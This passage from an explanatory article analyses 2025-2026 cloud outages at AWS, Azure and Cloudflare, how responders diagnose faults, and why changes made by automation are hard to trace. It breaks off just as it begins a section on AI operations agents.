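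The symptoms led responders to suspect a traffic surge. Microsoft determined three hours after the first alert that overall traffic had not risen, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which quotes the preliminary report. The load on each server was high because other servers had disappeared. Engineers restarted many servers, but they stopped responding again when traffic reached them, much as the server in the retry example did.

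In the Azure gateway incident of September 30, 2026, two changes overloaded a service that could probably have handled either one alone. Microsoft had temporarily blocked operating system updates for a group of gateways. When the block expired, many updates resumed within a short period, and the restarting gateways all requested their configurations from the control plane. An earlier change had slowed down these requests.

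The two effects multiply. Suppose the control plane can work on 100 requests at a time. Normally 50 requests arrive each second and each takes one second, so it is working on 50 at any moment. If a change makes each request take 1.5 seconds, the number rises to 75, and the engineers who made the change see no errors. If instead 90 requests arrive each second and each still takes one second, the number rises to 90, which is also under the limit. With both changes, the control plane would need to work on 135 requests at once, so requests pile up.

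Pausing the updates brought only temporary relief, although by this arithmetic it should have been enough. Moving traffic elsewhere also helped only temporarily, and recovery had to wait for the rollback. Gateways that had already restarted may still have been requesting their configurations, or a backlog may have built up, but Microsoft doesn't say.

### Why the latest change may be the wrong suspect

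Responders often begin by asking what changed most recently. This is a good habit. When Google studied its own postmortems, it attributed about two-thirds of triggers to new software versions and configuration changes. But the question can mislead responders if the harmful change came long before the harm or if nobody recorded it as a change.

Neither assumption is safe in these outages. Microsoft's engineers spent part of November 12 reversing recent updates, but the defect dated from July. The expiry of a block triggered the Azure gateway incident, so a list of that day's deployments might not have included the trigger. An unusual delay caused the race between the Enactors, without any new code. In 2015, DynamoDB became vulnerable because its customers gradually adopted a feature, which no deployment record at AWS would have shown as a single change.

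Engineers can miss even a recent deployment if they check the wrong service. In the Sweden Central incident of September 29, 2026, engineers reviewed deployments of the Azure OpenAI Service at 11:21 UTC, but the deployment that triggered the failure was to a different internal service. It had cleared that service's caches at a busy time of day, and traffic to a shared backend service rose to about 20 times its normal level. More than five hours passed before Microsoft connected the deployment to the increase in traffic.

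Reversing the latest change can stop a failure even when the failure also depends on an older defect. In the online shop, restoring the old timeout stopped the errors although the connection leak remained. Microsoft might have prevented the outage by moving the Teams traffic back before the gateways began to fail in large numbers. Once the cascade had started, too few working servers were left for that to be enough. Huang and colleagues found more than one trigger in 45% of their cases, so engineers who stop at the first plausible change will often miss another that matters. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) are trying to find dangerous combinations in advance. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, they combine mathematical models of queues with simulators and test services to predict when a service is vulnerable, although they demonstrate this on a simple example.

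### Are such failures inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such accidents before cloud computing existed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot readily see. The other is tight coupling, in which one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and little time to think. A university, in his scheme, is complex but loosely coupled, so its failures seldom spread before someone can deal with them. In a system with both properties, he argued, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, however careful the staff are. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because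 they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

AWS's outage fits Perrow's account well. The Enactors interacted in a way nobody had planned for, and customers lost access to the database as soon as the record was empty. Perrow also warned that safety devices add interactions of their own. The race needed two Enactors, and AWS ran more than one only to have spares. In the Azure incident, some gateways came in redundant pairs so that Microsoft could update one at a time. The software marked a gateway as healthy before its routes were restored, then updated its partner, and some customers lost both.

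One objection is that redundancy works nearly all the time, and nobody writes a public report when it does. Disks fail and servers crash every day in large data centers without customers noticing. Even in these outages, backup arrangements limited the damage. DynamoDB customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies. The affected Azure gateways stopped relying on the control plane after about 30 minutes, loaded their last saved configurations and reconnected automatically, more than an hour before engineers understood the problem. Perrow's theory also doesn't specify how often normal accidents should occur, so neither a long period without outages nor a sudden outage is strong evidence against it.

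The objection seems right about most faults, and it weakens any claim that redundancy does more harm than good. But redundancy handles independent failures, such as a dead disk, much better than failures that the copies share. Microsoft's gateway servers all ran the same defective code, so moving traffic from one to another only exposed the next server to the load that had stopped the first. Redundancy also affects which faults engineers see. Because it handles the simple ones automatically, the incidents that reach engineers include a larger share in which the usual protections have failed or are contributing to the problem.

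## How do engineers search for a fault, and what slows them?

Responders begin with a symptom and many possible causes. Each check rules out some causes or makes others more likely, so diagnosis is a form of search. A simple calculation of how long an ideal search would take suggests that the size of modern systems is not the main reason real searches take hours.

### The arithmetic of an ideal search

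Suppose a failure has 1,000 possible causes, all equally likely, and exactly one is responsible. An engineer runs yes/no tests, such as checking whether the errors come only from servers with the latest update, and chooses each test to split the remaining causes in half. The first answer leaves 500 causes, the second leaves 250, and the tenth leaves one. At five minutes per test, the search takes 50 minutes.

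Real tests are less reliable. A graph may lag behind events, or a restart may seem to work because traffic happened to fall at the same moment. If a test is right only 80% of the time, a "yes" lowers the combined probability of the other half of the list from 50% to 20% rather than eliminating it. Information theory measures this progress in bits. A perfect test provides one bit when both answers are equally likely, while a test that is right with probability *p* provides 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits, or about 0.28 when *p* is 0.8. Finding one cause among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10, so the responder needs roughly 36 tests and three hours.

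| How often each test is right | Bits per test | Tests needed | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 50 min |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 | 1 h 35 min |
| 80% | 0.28 | 36 | 3 h |
| 70% | 0.12 | 84 | 7 h |

In this calculation, the reliability of the tests matters far more than the number of components. Doubling the list to 2,000 causes adds five minutes to a search with perfect tests and 18 minutes to one with 80% reliable tests, whereas raising reliability from 80% to 90% nearly halves the search time. If the failure requires two of the 1,000 conditions at once, there are almost 500,000 possible pairs. Finding the right pair would take 95 minutes with perfect tests and 5 hours 40 minutes with 80% reliable tests.

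Most of the assumptions behind the estimate of 36 tests favor the responder. It assumes that the true cause is on the list, that every test divides the remaining probability evenly, that errors in different tests are unrelated, and that the system doesn't change during the search. In a real incident, the true cause may be missing from the list because nobody knew that two components affected each other. Few available tests rule out half the suspects. Checking the same faulty graph three times gives the same wrong answer each time, and automation may change the system between tests. The estimate is also an average for someone who weighs every result perfectly, and reaching near-certainty would take a few more tests.

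Responders can search faster because some causes are much more likely than others. Suppose half of all failures come from the ten most recent changes, each test takes five minutes, and one test can show whether any of those changes is to blame. If one is, three or four more tests will identify it, and the search ends within 25 minutes. If none is, the responder has lost only five minutes. This is why responders ask about recent changes first, even though the answer sometimes misleads them.

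*Demystifying the Fight Against Complexity* (Sruthi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is based on 93 accounts by developers who had diagnosed failures in 15 widely used open-source systems. The accounts contain 1,740 steps, or about 19 per case, though many steps are reasoning rather than tests. In a separate sample of 20 public Google Cloud postmortems, finding the cause took 169 minutes on average and made up 62.5% of the incident time. That share is larger than at AWS, Cloudflare or the Azure gateways, though the public record is similarly selective.

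The developers typically followed three or four causal links before looking at data or trying something. About 11% of their steps were interventions on the live system, such as restarting a program or changing a setting. In just over half of these, the developer was still unsure of the cause. An intervention can be an excellent test of a suspected cause. For example, one developer who suspected part of a storage system restarted it and ruled it out when the delays continued.

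Interventions can also backfire, as 2.6% of them did. Another developer thought a function was slow because it kept locking and unlocking a shared resource, and removed the lock. The real problem was that the function's loop ran too many times. Without the lock, it ran faster and overwhelmed the main server. Sruthi and colleagues acknowledge that developers are more likely to write up hard cases than easy ones, so the typical search is probably shorter than 19 steps.

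### What studies of responders have found

Resilience engineering is the study of how people keep complex systems working despite surprises. Much of it builds on the work of David Woods of Ohio State University, who calls diagnosing and handling a fault "anomaly response". Studies of industrial control rooms, particularly in nuclear power plants, found that operators have to diagnose a problem while also containing its effects. As the damage grows, containment can take over from diagnosis, as it did on a small scale with the online shop's waiting room. Woods calls this the shift to "disturbance management".

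Woods and Jennifer Watts-Englert also compared how NASA teams handled unexpected events on two space shuttle missions, one that ended well and one that ended in tragedy. According to Surfing Complexity's *Treating uncertainty as a first-class concern* (2023), they found that the successful team dealt with uncertainty through "cooperative advocacy", a way of bringing different perspectives into the response, and that the other team did not. Because two missions differ in many ways, the comparison can only suggest why one ended better.

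The first major study of web engineers was a master's thesis at Lund University, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015). It reconstructs one outage at Etsy, an online marketplace, on December 4, 2014. Five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers responded. Allspaw combined their chat transcripts with records of the graphs they opened, the alarms that fired and the code they changed, then interviewed them with these records as prompts. A blog summary, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the timeline.

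At 1:06 p.m., during the holiday shopping season, people began to report that Etsy's personalized homepage had fallen back to a generic list of popular items. At 1:18 the engineers noticed that requests for the homepage's sidebar had become very slow. They first suspected a "featured shop" panel. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to requests for one particular shop, which had closed, and at 1:36 they found that one of the recent blog posts shown in the sidebar linked to it. Etsy's software normally kept copies of responses, but not of error messages, so every view of the homepage sent a new request for the closed shop. The engineers unpublished the post and had the sidebar running again, without the blog panel, by 2:15.

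Allspaw identified four rules of thumb that the engineers used. They looked first for a recent software change that matched the symptoms. If they found none, they widened the search to anything they could think of. They followed the line of investigation that came most easily to mind, usually because the symptoms resembled a recent incident or a memorably difficult one. When they changed code, they relied more on a colleague's review than on automated tests, and twice they didn't wait for the tests to finish. The first rule helped little that day because the trigger was the closing of a shop rather than a software change. The engineers still found the source in only half an hour, after discussing five theories. But this was one outage at one company, and people who already know the answer may misremember what they thought beforehand, even with a transcript in front of them.

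SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017) covers more companies in less detail. The SNAFUcatchers are a group of researchers and companies that included Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. About 20 people met in New York in March 2017, and each company presented one of its incidents for the others to question. In all three cases, the engineers discovered that some part of their system did not work as they had believed. They first looked broadly for anything unusual, then quickly formed, tested and dropped several theories.

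In one case, a group of servers was starting up extremely slowly, and even the simplest command typed on the main server took minutes. Engineers found nothing wrong with that server, the others or the network. They switched to a backup server, which soon slowed down too. The cause was a log-processing program downstream of the servers, which had almost stopped accepting messages. The servers ran a program that recorded every command an engineer typed, partly for use in postmortems, and each command had to wait while that program tried to write to the blocked log. The engineers did not consider a cause outside the servers until late in the response.

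The companies chose their own cases, and in each one the responders had prevented a full outage, so the workshop could not compare good responses with bad ones. *Approaching Overload* (Grayson, 2019) uses chat logs written during the incidents instead of presentations given afterwards. Grayson selected four unusual incidents donated by SNAFUcatchers members and charted when each theory appeared, which signals prompted it, and whether anyone acted on it. Responders filled gaps in their understanding as they went, and they struggled most when a fault produced effects far from its source. Automation mostly dealt with overload by dropping work or doing it less thoroughly, while people also brought in more resources and moved work to quieter times. Grayson notes that the chat logs came without the matching machine data. They also leave out any theory that a responder considered but never typed.

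These three studies largely agree, but they are not fully independent, because Allspaw's outage happened at Etsy, which belonged to the group behind the other two. Chan and Cooper (2020) provide separate evidence from Google in *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*. They chose 20 recent incidents, read the postmortems and interviewed the first responders. All the responders had started with graphs of basic measurements and checked broadly for the broken component, and most turned to logs and traces only after finding it. Product engineers tended to open the logs earlier than reliability engineers, who look after many services and know each one's code less well. Like the engineers in the other studies, the responders repeatedly formed theories and tested them. That general pattern seems well supported, but none of these studies is large enough to show what share of the time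 each difficulty takes up.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

Cloudflare's outage shows how a capable team can begin with a wrong theory for good reasons. The company scores each request to its customers' websites by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model needs a file that lists the traits, or features, it considers. Cloudflare's software rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in the network, because bots change their behavior quickly.

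At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file. The change, meant to improve security, let users see details of some underlying tables that had been hidden. The program that builds the file queried the database for a list of columns without specifying which set of tables to use. After the change, it received the same columns more than once and wrote the duplicates into the file. The software that handles web traffic had set aside memory for at most 200 features, well above the usual 60 or so. The new file exceeded that limit, so the software crashed and visitors saw error pages. Prince says the file doubled in size, although the number of features must have more than tripled to pass 200.

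The failure was intermittent at first because Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually. Every five minutes, the file-building program ran on some part of the database, and it produced a bad file if that part already had the new permissions. The network failed when a bad file went out and recovered when a good one did. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes how the same test of the same website could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Eventually the whole database had the new permissions, so every file was bad and the errors became steady.

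An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers started investigating a minute later. They first noticed slow responses from Workers KV, a storage service that several other Cloudflare products use. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, which are sensible responses to overload but could not repair a bad file. Then the status page where Cloudflare tells customers about outages also went down. This turned out to be a coincidence, but because another company hosts the page independently of Cloudflare's network, some engineers thought an attacker might be targeting both. In the incident chat, people worried that the recent very large attacks by Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices, were continuing.

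At 13:05, engineers made Workers KV and a login service bypass the newest version of the traffic software, and errors fell. The older version also received the bad file, but it gave every request a bot score of zero instead of crashing. Customers on that version saw no error pages, but some blocked real visitors as bots. The fault therefore produced different symptoms on the two versions. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was responsible, and at 14:30 a good copy was in place worldwide.

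The engineers' suspicion of an attack was wrong but reasonable, given what they could see. Prince says that it was very unusual for an internal error to clear up by itself, and an attacker can stop and start at will. The outside status page also failed at the same moment, which seemed to be independent evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose the engineers first thought an internal fault four times as likely as an attack, that on-and-off failures are three times as likely in an attack, and that losing the status page at the same moment is 20 times as likely. Together, the two observations would turn odds of 4 to 1 against an attack into odds of 15 to 1 in favor, so someone who reasoned perfectly from those beliefs would also have suspected an attack.

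### Judging the search afterwards

The timing of the failures was a clue to their cause, but it is easier to see in hindsight. The network could switch between working and failing only when a new file arrived, which happened every five minutes, and such regular intervals suggest a scheduled job much more than an attacker. But whether each file was good or bad depended partly on chance, so the network might have failed for three intervals, recovered for one and failed again. The engineers also had no particular reason to measure the intervals until they suspected a file.

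Cook warns that hindsight bias makes a postmortem's readers give the useful clue too much weight and forget the signals that competed with it. The permissions change appears near the top of Prince's account, and readers know it matters. But at 11:32, this database change had no obvious link to a slow storage service.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgments of decisions that went well. SNAFUcatchers give the example of a company that decides not to open for business because it can't confirm that its systems are working properly. If the decision prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster, and critics can call the lost day of trade needless. People criticized in this way may be slower to act next time.

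It is fairer to judge the responders' guess by how often it would be right given the same evidence. On the invented odds above, 15 of every 16 incidents that looked like Cloudflare's would have been attacks, so a rule against suspecting attacks early would do more harm than good. It is reasonable to criticize Cloudflare for letting a file reach every machine without checking its size, and the company has promised to treat its own files as cautiously as files from users. But that criticism is about the system's design and doesn't depend on what the responders should have guessed.

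### Holding on to a wrong theory

A reasonable first theory becomes a problem when responders keep it despite contrary evidence. Psychologists call this fixation, and it often involves explaining away each new fact to preserve the theory. Prince does not say when the engineers dropped the attack theory, so it's unclear whether fixation delayed Cloudflare. They held the theory for at most a little over two hours, until they became confident about the file.

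The ideal search shows why a responder should be slow to discard a possibility for good. Someone who treats every 80% test as conclusive will cross out half the list each time and finish in only 50 minutes. But all ten answers will be right in only 11% of such searches. In the rest, the responder will cross out the right cause and end up with a wrong one. One developer in the study by Sruthi and colleagues lost a lot of time by wrongly ruling out the Amazon service that ran the company's software.

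A remedy that partly works is especially misleading. In another STELLA case, a company's system for building and testing software stopped responding. Engineers shut down its worker machines and restarted the system, which seemed to solve the problem. When the alarm returned, they repeated these steps, and things improved for a while. The fault was in a message server that an outside company hosted. The server's control screen showed it as healthy, and the outside company assured the engineers that it was fine. But they noticed errors from the server in their own logs, did not believe the assurances, and moved to a new server, which worked.

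Suggestions can also contribute to fixation. In a conference talk on automation, Nolan (2023) warned that people tend to think of fewer alternatives when given a specific recommendation. This concern also applies to AI systems that propose causes. Allspaw's third rule carries a similar risk, because engineers easily recall last week's incident even when a different fault is producing the same symptoms.

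The engineers at Etsy avoided this by checking every stated theory against new evidence, and they switched from the featured shop to the blog panel within minutes of finding the link. Such a check works best if the responder decides beforehand which result would count against the theory. Someone who has just joined can also question a theory more easily, because they haven't spent an hour defending it. Grayson suggested giving a person or a tool the job of watching the team's theories and prompting the team to consider others. She had not tested the idea, and a person who objects to everything could waste a lot of time.

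Responders can also limit the effect of a wrong guess by working on several possibilities at once. Once Cloudflare's engineers suspected the file, they pursued more than one repair in parallel, and restoring an old copy turned out to be the fastest. Their bypass at 13:05 had reduced the harm before they were confident of the cause. Both measures need enough people, and adding people has drawbacks.

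### The cost of working together

Adding people can shorten a search, but coordinating them can take up much of the time saved. Three responders who each run a perfect test at the same time can split 1,000 causes eight ways in five minutes, so they need four rounds and 20 minutes where one person would need 50. If they spend another five minutes after each round comparing results and agreeing on the next tests, the search takes 40 minutes, and the two extra people save ten minutes instead of 30.

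Surfing Complexity (2026) makes the general point that coordination takes more effort and time as a group grows. Three people form three pairs who might need to exchange information, while ten people form 45. Allspaw (2021), in another conference talk, pointed out that briefing a newcomer takes attention away from the incident. If five specialists join one after another and each needs a ten-minute briefing, the person who understands the problem best loses 50 minutes of thinking time. A shared written summary takes less time, but someone has to stop and write it, and it soon goes out of date.

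Managers and customers also need information. SNAFUcatchers describe a conflict, since the people who could best estimate how long the repair will take are the ones trying to make it. Constant requests for updates slow them down, but the rest of the company can't plan without updates. Engineers at the workshop were grateful for colleagues who saw that they were busy and left them alone. Some companies have someone who isn't working on the repair keep others informed.

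Organizations usually appoint an incident commander to direct the responders and make the main decisions. Maguire (2020) reports in *The Secret Lives of SREs* that this can delay the repair. In a three-year doctoral study of 62 incidents at four organizations, she found that experienced responders coordinate in subtle ways while they do the technical work, and that tools intended to help can add to the mental effort. One plausible reason for the delay is that decisions have to wait for a single person who is also trying to follow everything happening.

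It can still work well for one person to direct the response. Chan and Cooper describe a Google engineer who received an alarm during a meeting, confirmed that users in several locations were affected, and called in her teammates. She had one of them redirect traffic away from the failing locations while she looked for the cause. They mitigated the problem in less than 20 minutes, and she traced it to a new line of code. But the incident was limited to one service, and one person could understand all of it. Maguire's criticism probably applies most to incidents that have become too complex for any one person to understand.

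An incident has to reach the right team before anyone can brief a specialist. In *Scouts*, Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) measured how often incidents at Microsoft Azure go to the wrong team. They used nine months of internal records on incidents that involved the physical networking team, which looks after every switch and router in the data centers. Incidents that went through several teams took ten times as long to resolve, on average, as those that went straight to the responsible team. In 58% of the incidents that passed through the networking team, either that team or another had investigated a problem that wasn't its own.

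The factor of ten overstates the effect of misrouting, because difficult incidents are more likely to be passed around in the first place. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but after reading 200 rerouted incidents in detail, they concluded that many of the detours were avoidable. In 122 of the incidents, at least one team had joined only because the failing service depended on its component, which could plausibly have caused the failure. More teams became involved when none of them was responsible. In one case, a customer could not connect to stored files, and engineers checked the storage, the network, the load balancer and Azure's firewalls before discovering that the customer had set up a firewall incorrectly. Customers' mistakes, or workloads too large for their machines, caused 28 of the 200 incidents.

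Gao and colleagues calculated that perfect routing would shorten the time to mitigation by 32% for minor incidents and 47.4% for medium ones. For the most severe, it would save only 0.15%, because Azure calls in every team at once. This avoids sending the incident to the wrong team but occupies many people who turn out not to be needed. Across all incidents, better routing could have saved an average of 97.6 hours of investigation a day.

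Even after everyone has been called in, they still lack a common understanding of the failure. Hochstein argues in Surfing Complexity's *Synthesis is harder than analysis* that companies divide their software into components so that no engineer has to understand all of it. This works well until a failure arises from the way components interact. Each responder knows only one part, so they have to work out together, under pressure, how the parts normally interact. The AWS and Azure outages described earlier were problems of this kind, and finding the right team faster would have helped little because no single team had the answer.

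Without that shared picture, responders can also add to the problem they are investigating. In another of Chan and Cooper's cases, a Google engineer was looking into a service whose success rate had fallen from 99.9% to 91%. A second engineer, responsible for a system the service relied on, noticed that the system was close to its capacity limit and tried to raise the limit. He misunderstood the configuration tool and removed a server instead. He thought the change was safe, so he didn't watch its effects closely. Errors rose in other locations, and the first engineer had to search through the logs of several systems to find out why. The two engineers had to compare notes before they could reverse the change and return to the original fault.

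## Why is it hard to trace a failure to a change made by automation or an AI agent?

The Google engineer who removed a server by mistake could tell his colleague what he had done. When software makes a change, or expands one that a person requested, possibly nobody knows about it. Responders then have to work out what happened from records, which may show what somebody requested instead of what the software did.

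### Azure West US, July 23, 2026

The network failure in Azure's West US region began when Microsoft started to repair a device that carries data over optical fiber. The device had become a risk to the network's reliability. Before such repairs, software moves traffic away from the device, so customers should not notice the work.

Hochstein's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) quotes much of Microsoft's final review. A defect in a program that works out which equipment a repair will affect expanded the request from one device to every optical device that carried traffic out of a datacenter. The datacenter has two redundant paths to Microsoft's wide-area network, which connects it to the outside world. A safety check is meant to confirm that at least one path will stay open, but it tested the devices one at a time and passed the request.

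Each of those tests could be correct and the overall result still wrong. Suppose there are two paths with 20 devices each. Isolating any one device leaves the other 39 to carry traffic, so every device passes its test. But isolating all 40 together leaves no path for traffic. Testing devices separately gives the same answer as testing them together when a request covers only one device, so the weakness could go unnoticed for years. Microsoft says it never designed the system to handle a whole datacenter's devices in one request.

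At 14:44 UTC, the automation withdrew routes from many devices at once. A route tells other networks which addresses they can reach through a router, and without it, they stop sending traffic through that router. Machines inside West US could still communicate with one another, but traffic entering or leaving the region failed. Microsoft's automated system for reversing bad changes detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but its commands needed the connections that the failure had cut.

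*The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) gives a timeline from Microsoft's preliminary review. By 14:45, one minute into the outage, responders were reviewing recent changes. They connected the routing problem with fiber maintenance sometime between 16:00 and 17:45. At 17:45 they began to reverse the change, which took 41 minutes. Diagnosis therefore took between 1 hour 16 minutes and 3 hours 1 minute.

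Engineers looked in the right place within a minute, but Microsoft says finding the cause took so long because the evidence suggested a different one. The physical links still worked, and neighboring routers still had working sessions with each other. Other companies' networks couldn't reach Azure, which suggested a fault in the wide-area network rather than in one datacenter. Engineers stopped all physical work in the region, but the software's preparations for the repair had already caused the harm. Microsoft says those preparations did not succeed, so the physical layer looked healthy and its engineers could not match the outage to the change.

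That last part is unclear. Hochstein's best guess is that it means the repair was missing from the event log because it never finished. The log may also have included the repair but described it as work on one device, which few engineers would expect to disconnect a region.

*Bad Brain*, a hostile commentary on the preliminary review from the blog flyingpenguin, argues that comparing two of Microsoft's own datasets should have revealed the cause, because the maintenance began and the routes disappeared in the same minute, 14:44. This is a fair criticism if few other changes started in that minute, but a company of Microsoft's size may have had a great many. The commentary also infers that the tools for observing the network went down with it, because Azure Monitor and Log Analytics were on the list of affected services. But that list shows what customers lost, and according to the timeline,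 Microsoft's own responders were still using telemetry to measure the damage between 15:00 and 16:00.

Another of the blogger's inferences has held up better. The preliminary review left it unclear whether the safety check had examined the original request or the expanded one. If it had examined the original, Microsoft would have checked a different request from the one it ran. The final review indicates that the check received the expanded request but passed it because it never added up the effects.

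Azure's customers had even less information, because their own change logs contained no record of Microsoft's repair. Barua, whose company monitors status pages, found 19 other online services that publicly linked their problems to the outage. Some did so within minutes, while others took more than three hours, although slow communication may have caused part of that delay.

### Cloudflare's clean-up job

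Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet. When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, Cloudflare's staff used to do it by hand. A mistake could disrupt live traffic, so engineers wrote a job to do it automatically. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) includes the code that went wrong.

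The job regularly requested a list of prefixes that were waiting for deletion, and then deleted them. This was the request:

```text
GET /v1/prefixes?pending_delete
```

The program that received the request checked whether `pending_delete` had a value. If it had any value, such as `pending_delete=true`, the program would have returned only the prefixes waiting for deletion. The request named the setting but left the value empty, so the program returned every customer prefix. The job then treated the whole list as waiting for deletion and started to work through it.

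Deletions began at 17:56 UTC, ten minutes after the new code went live. Engineers got involved at 18:13 because one of Cloudflare's own websites was returning errors, and they paged the team responsible for the address system at 18:21. An engineer identified the job and shut it down at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes.

Engineers diagnosed this failure much faster than the one in West US. It probably helped that the job was still deleting things, and gradually enough that about three-quarters of the prefixes were untouched. It also helped if engineers checked releases rather than code changes. A programmer had merged the faulty code on February 5, so a list of code changes from the day of the failure would not have included it.

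Repairing the damage took until 23:03. Many customers had lost only the announcement of their addresses and could restore it themselves from a control panel. Others had also lost the settings that connected their addresses to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send those settings to every machine at the edge of the network. (Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours 7 minutes, but their timeline from first impact to last repair is an hour shorter.) Cloudflare's tests for this part of the system followed the steps a customer would take, and nobody had tested what would happen when a job changed customers' data without a customer asking for it.

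In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein (2026) says he at first misread the failure. He had the published code and no customers waiting, but he had seen several outages in which a programmer forgot to limit a query, so that it returned everything, and he posted that this was another. The programmer had included a limit, but in a form that the program receiving the query ignored.

He also points out that the job was part of a program to make Cloudflare more reliable. The repair in West US was also meant to improve reliability. Both companies had reason to act, because manual deletion and a failing device were dangers too.

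### Between the request and the result

A similar failure hit Azure on February 2, 2026. A recurring security job was supposed to turn off anonymous access to storage accounts. A data synchronization problem led it to include accounts that needed anonymous access so that virtual machines could download add-on software from them. Customers had trouble creating virtual machines in many regions, and jobs on GitHub waited in queues until they timed out. According to Microsoft's preliminary review, monitoring detected the failures after nine minutes, but engineers needed 92 minutes to identify the job and disable it. They had successfully tested a way to restore access three minutes earlier, before they had found the cause.

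| Incident | What people wanted | What the software set out to do | What responders saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure West US | Isolate one optical device for a repair | Isolate every optical device leaving a datacenter | Other networks could not reach the region |
| Cloudflare | Delete the prefixes that customers had given up | Delete every customer prefix | Websites were unreachable |
| Azure storage | Turn off anonymous access where it wasn't needed | Turn it off for some accounts that needed it | Customers could not create virtual machines |

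Responders start with the last column. If they look for recent changes, they will mostly find descriptions like those in the second column, which all sound harmless. The error is in the third column, and finding it requires a record of the exact list of devices, prefixes or accounts that the software produced. The person who approved the original request may not be able to help, because they never saw that list.

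Reviewing a request more carefully before it runs won't catch this kind of error either, unless someone reviews the software's version of the request. Gradual rollout is a better protection, but it can fail for the same reason. Microsoft introduced the storage job one region at a time, but the synchronization problem caused it to change accounts in every region within a short period.

A long delay can also make it hard to link a failure to the change that caused it. In December 2025, Microsoft was gradually changing the database configuration of a service that gives administrators temporary privileges. The rollout began on December 15, passed through several stages without errors and reached a group of busier servers late on Friday, December 19. Customers first had trouble on Monday morning, about 58 hours later. Engineers restarted databases and added capacity, with only partial success.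 At 16:37, eight and a half hours after the trouble began, they reversed the configuration change. They had not connected it with the incident, but could try this because it was easy to reverse. The service recovered within two hours. Microsoft has since started work on a tool that helps engineers link a failure to an earlier configuration change.

### Automation surprises

Airline pilots dealt with unexpected software behavior long before cloud engineers did. Researchers call these events "automation surprises", also the title of a handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997). They occur when flight automation takes an action the crew did not expect, or fails to take one they did expect.

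*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and their instructors. A surprise begins when the crew's idea of what the automation will do differs from what it is set up to do. A pilot may have entered a command in the wrong mode, or the system may have switched modes by itself. Crews generally noticed the difference when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off, rather than from their displays. By then they might have little time to recover. Pilots asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

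Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when three conditions combine: the automation acts without immediate human instruction, people don't fully understand how it works in different situations, and it gives them little information about what it is doing or will do next. The West US incident met all three to some degree. Nobody had instructed the software to isolate a whole datacenter, the safety check's designers had never considered such a request, and the links looked healthy throughout.

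The comparison with pilots probably understates the difficulty for cloud engineers. Pilots know that the autopilot is flying, and one comment from the training managers was that the most important thing to learn is "when to click it off". Responders at Microsoft and Cloudflare first had to find out which of many programs was acting, or that a program had acted at all.

Woods and Sarter also describe an "escalation principle". As a situation becomes more unusual or urgent, people need to monitor more things and communicate more with one another. If the automation takes effort to understand or direct, most of that effort falls in the same busy period. This helps explain why software that saves work on an ordinary day can add work during an incident.

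Pilots made these mistakes in simulators and occasionally on real flights, nearly always without harm, because their experience let them recover. Only a small number of accidents involved these mistakes. Woods and Sarter could not tell from the data whether the problem was growing.

### How often automation complicates an incident

The VOID has tried to measure something similar for software. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched its collection of more than 10,000 public incident reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm". The search found 459 reports, and 189 remained in the final dataset. The study labeled each report with one or more of six codes:

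| Code | What it most likely records |
|---|---|
| Detection | Automation revealed the problem |
| Contributing factor | Automation helped to cause it |
| Hindering remediation | Automation got in the way of the repair |
| Involved in solution | Automation was part of the repair |
| Manual intervention | People had to step in |
| Action item | The company planned work on automation afterwards |

People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents, or about 142 of the 189. In its announcement of the study, the VOID (2024) adds that automation often had several roles in the same incident. Sometimes it made things worse, for example by overloading a service with retries or interfering with access to logs, and sometimes it made the situation harder to understand.

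The 75% figure doesn't show that automation usually fails. If a company's automation repairs 990 of 1,000 faults without help and the company publishes reports only on the other ten, a researcher who reads them will find that people had to intervene every time. The keyword search also misses reports that describe automation in other words, and the 189 reports are less than 2% of the collection.

The study supports the narrower claim that people usually have to finish the repair when an incident involves automation and is serious enough for a public report. According to the VOID, these incidents tend to be more complicated than the ones the automation was built for.

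### What changes when the software is an AI agent

Once Cloudflare's engineers had found the job that was deleting prefixes, two short pieces of code showed why it was doing so, and another run under the same conditions would have done the same thing. An operations agent's actions are harder to explain because they depend on its instructions, the telemetry it has just retrieved and the model behind it. The agent's code shows which actions it could have taken, but not why it took a particular one. Running the agent again may not help, because the system has changed since then and a model can give different answers to the same question.

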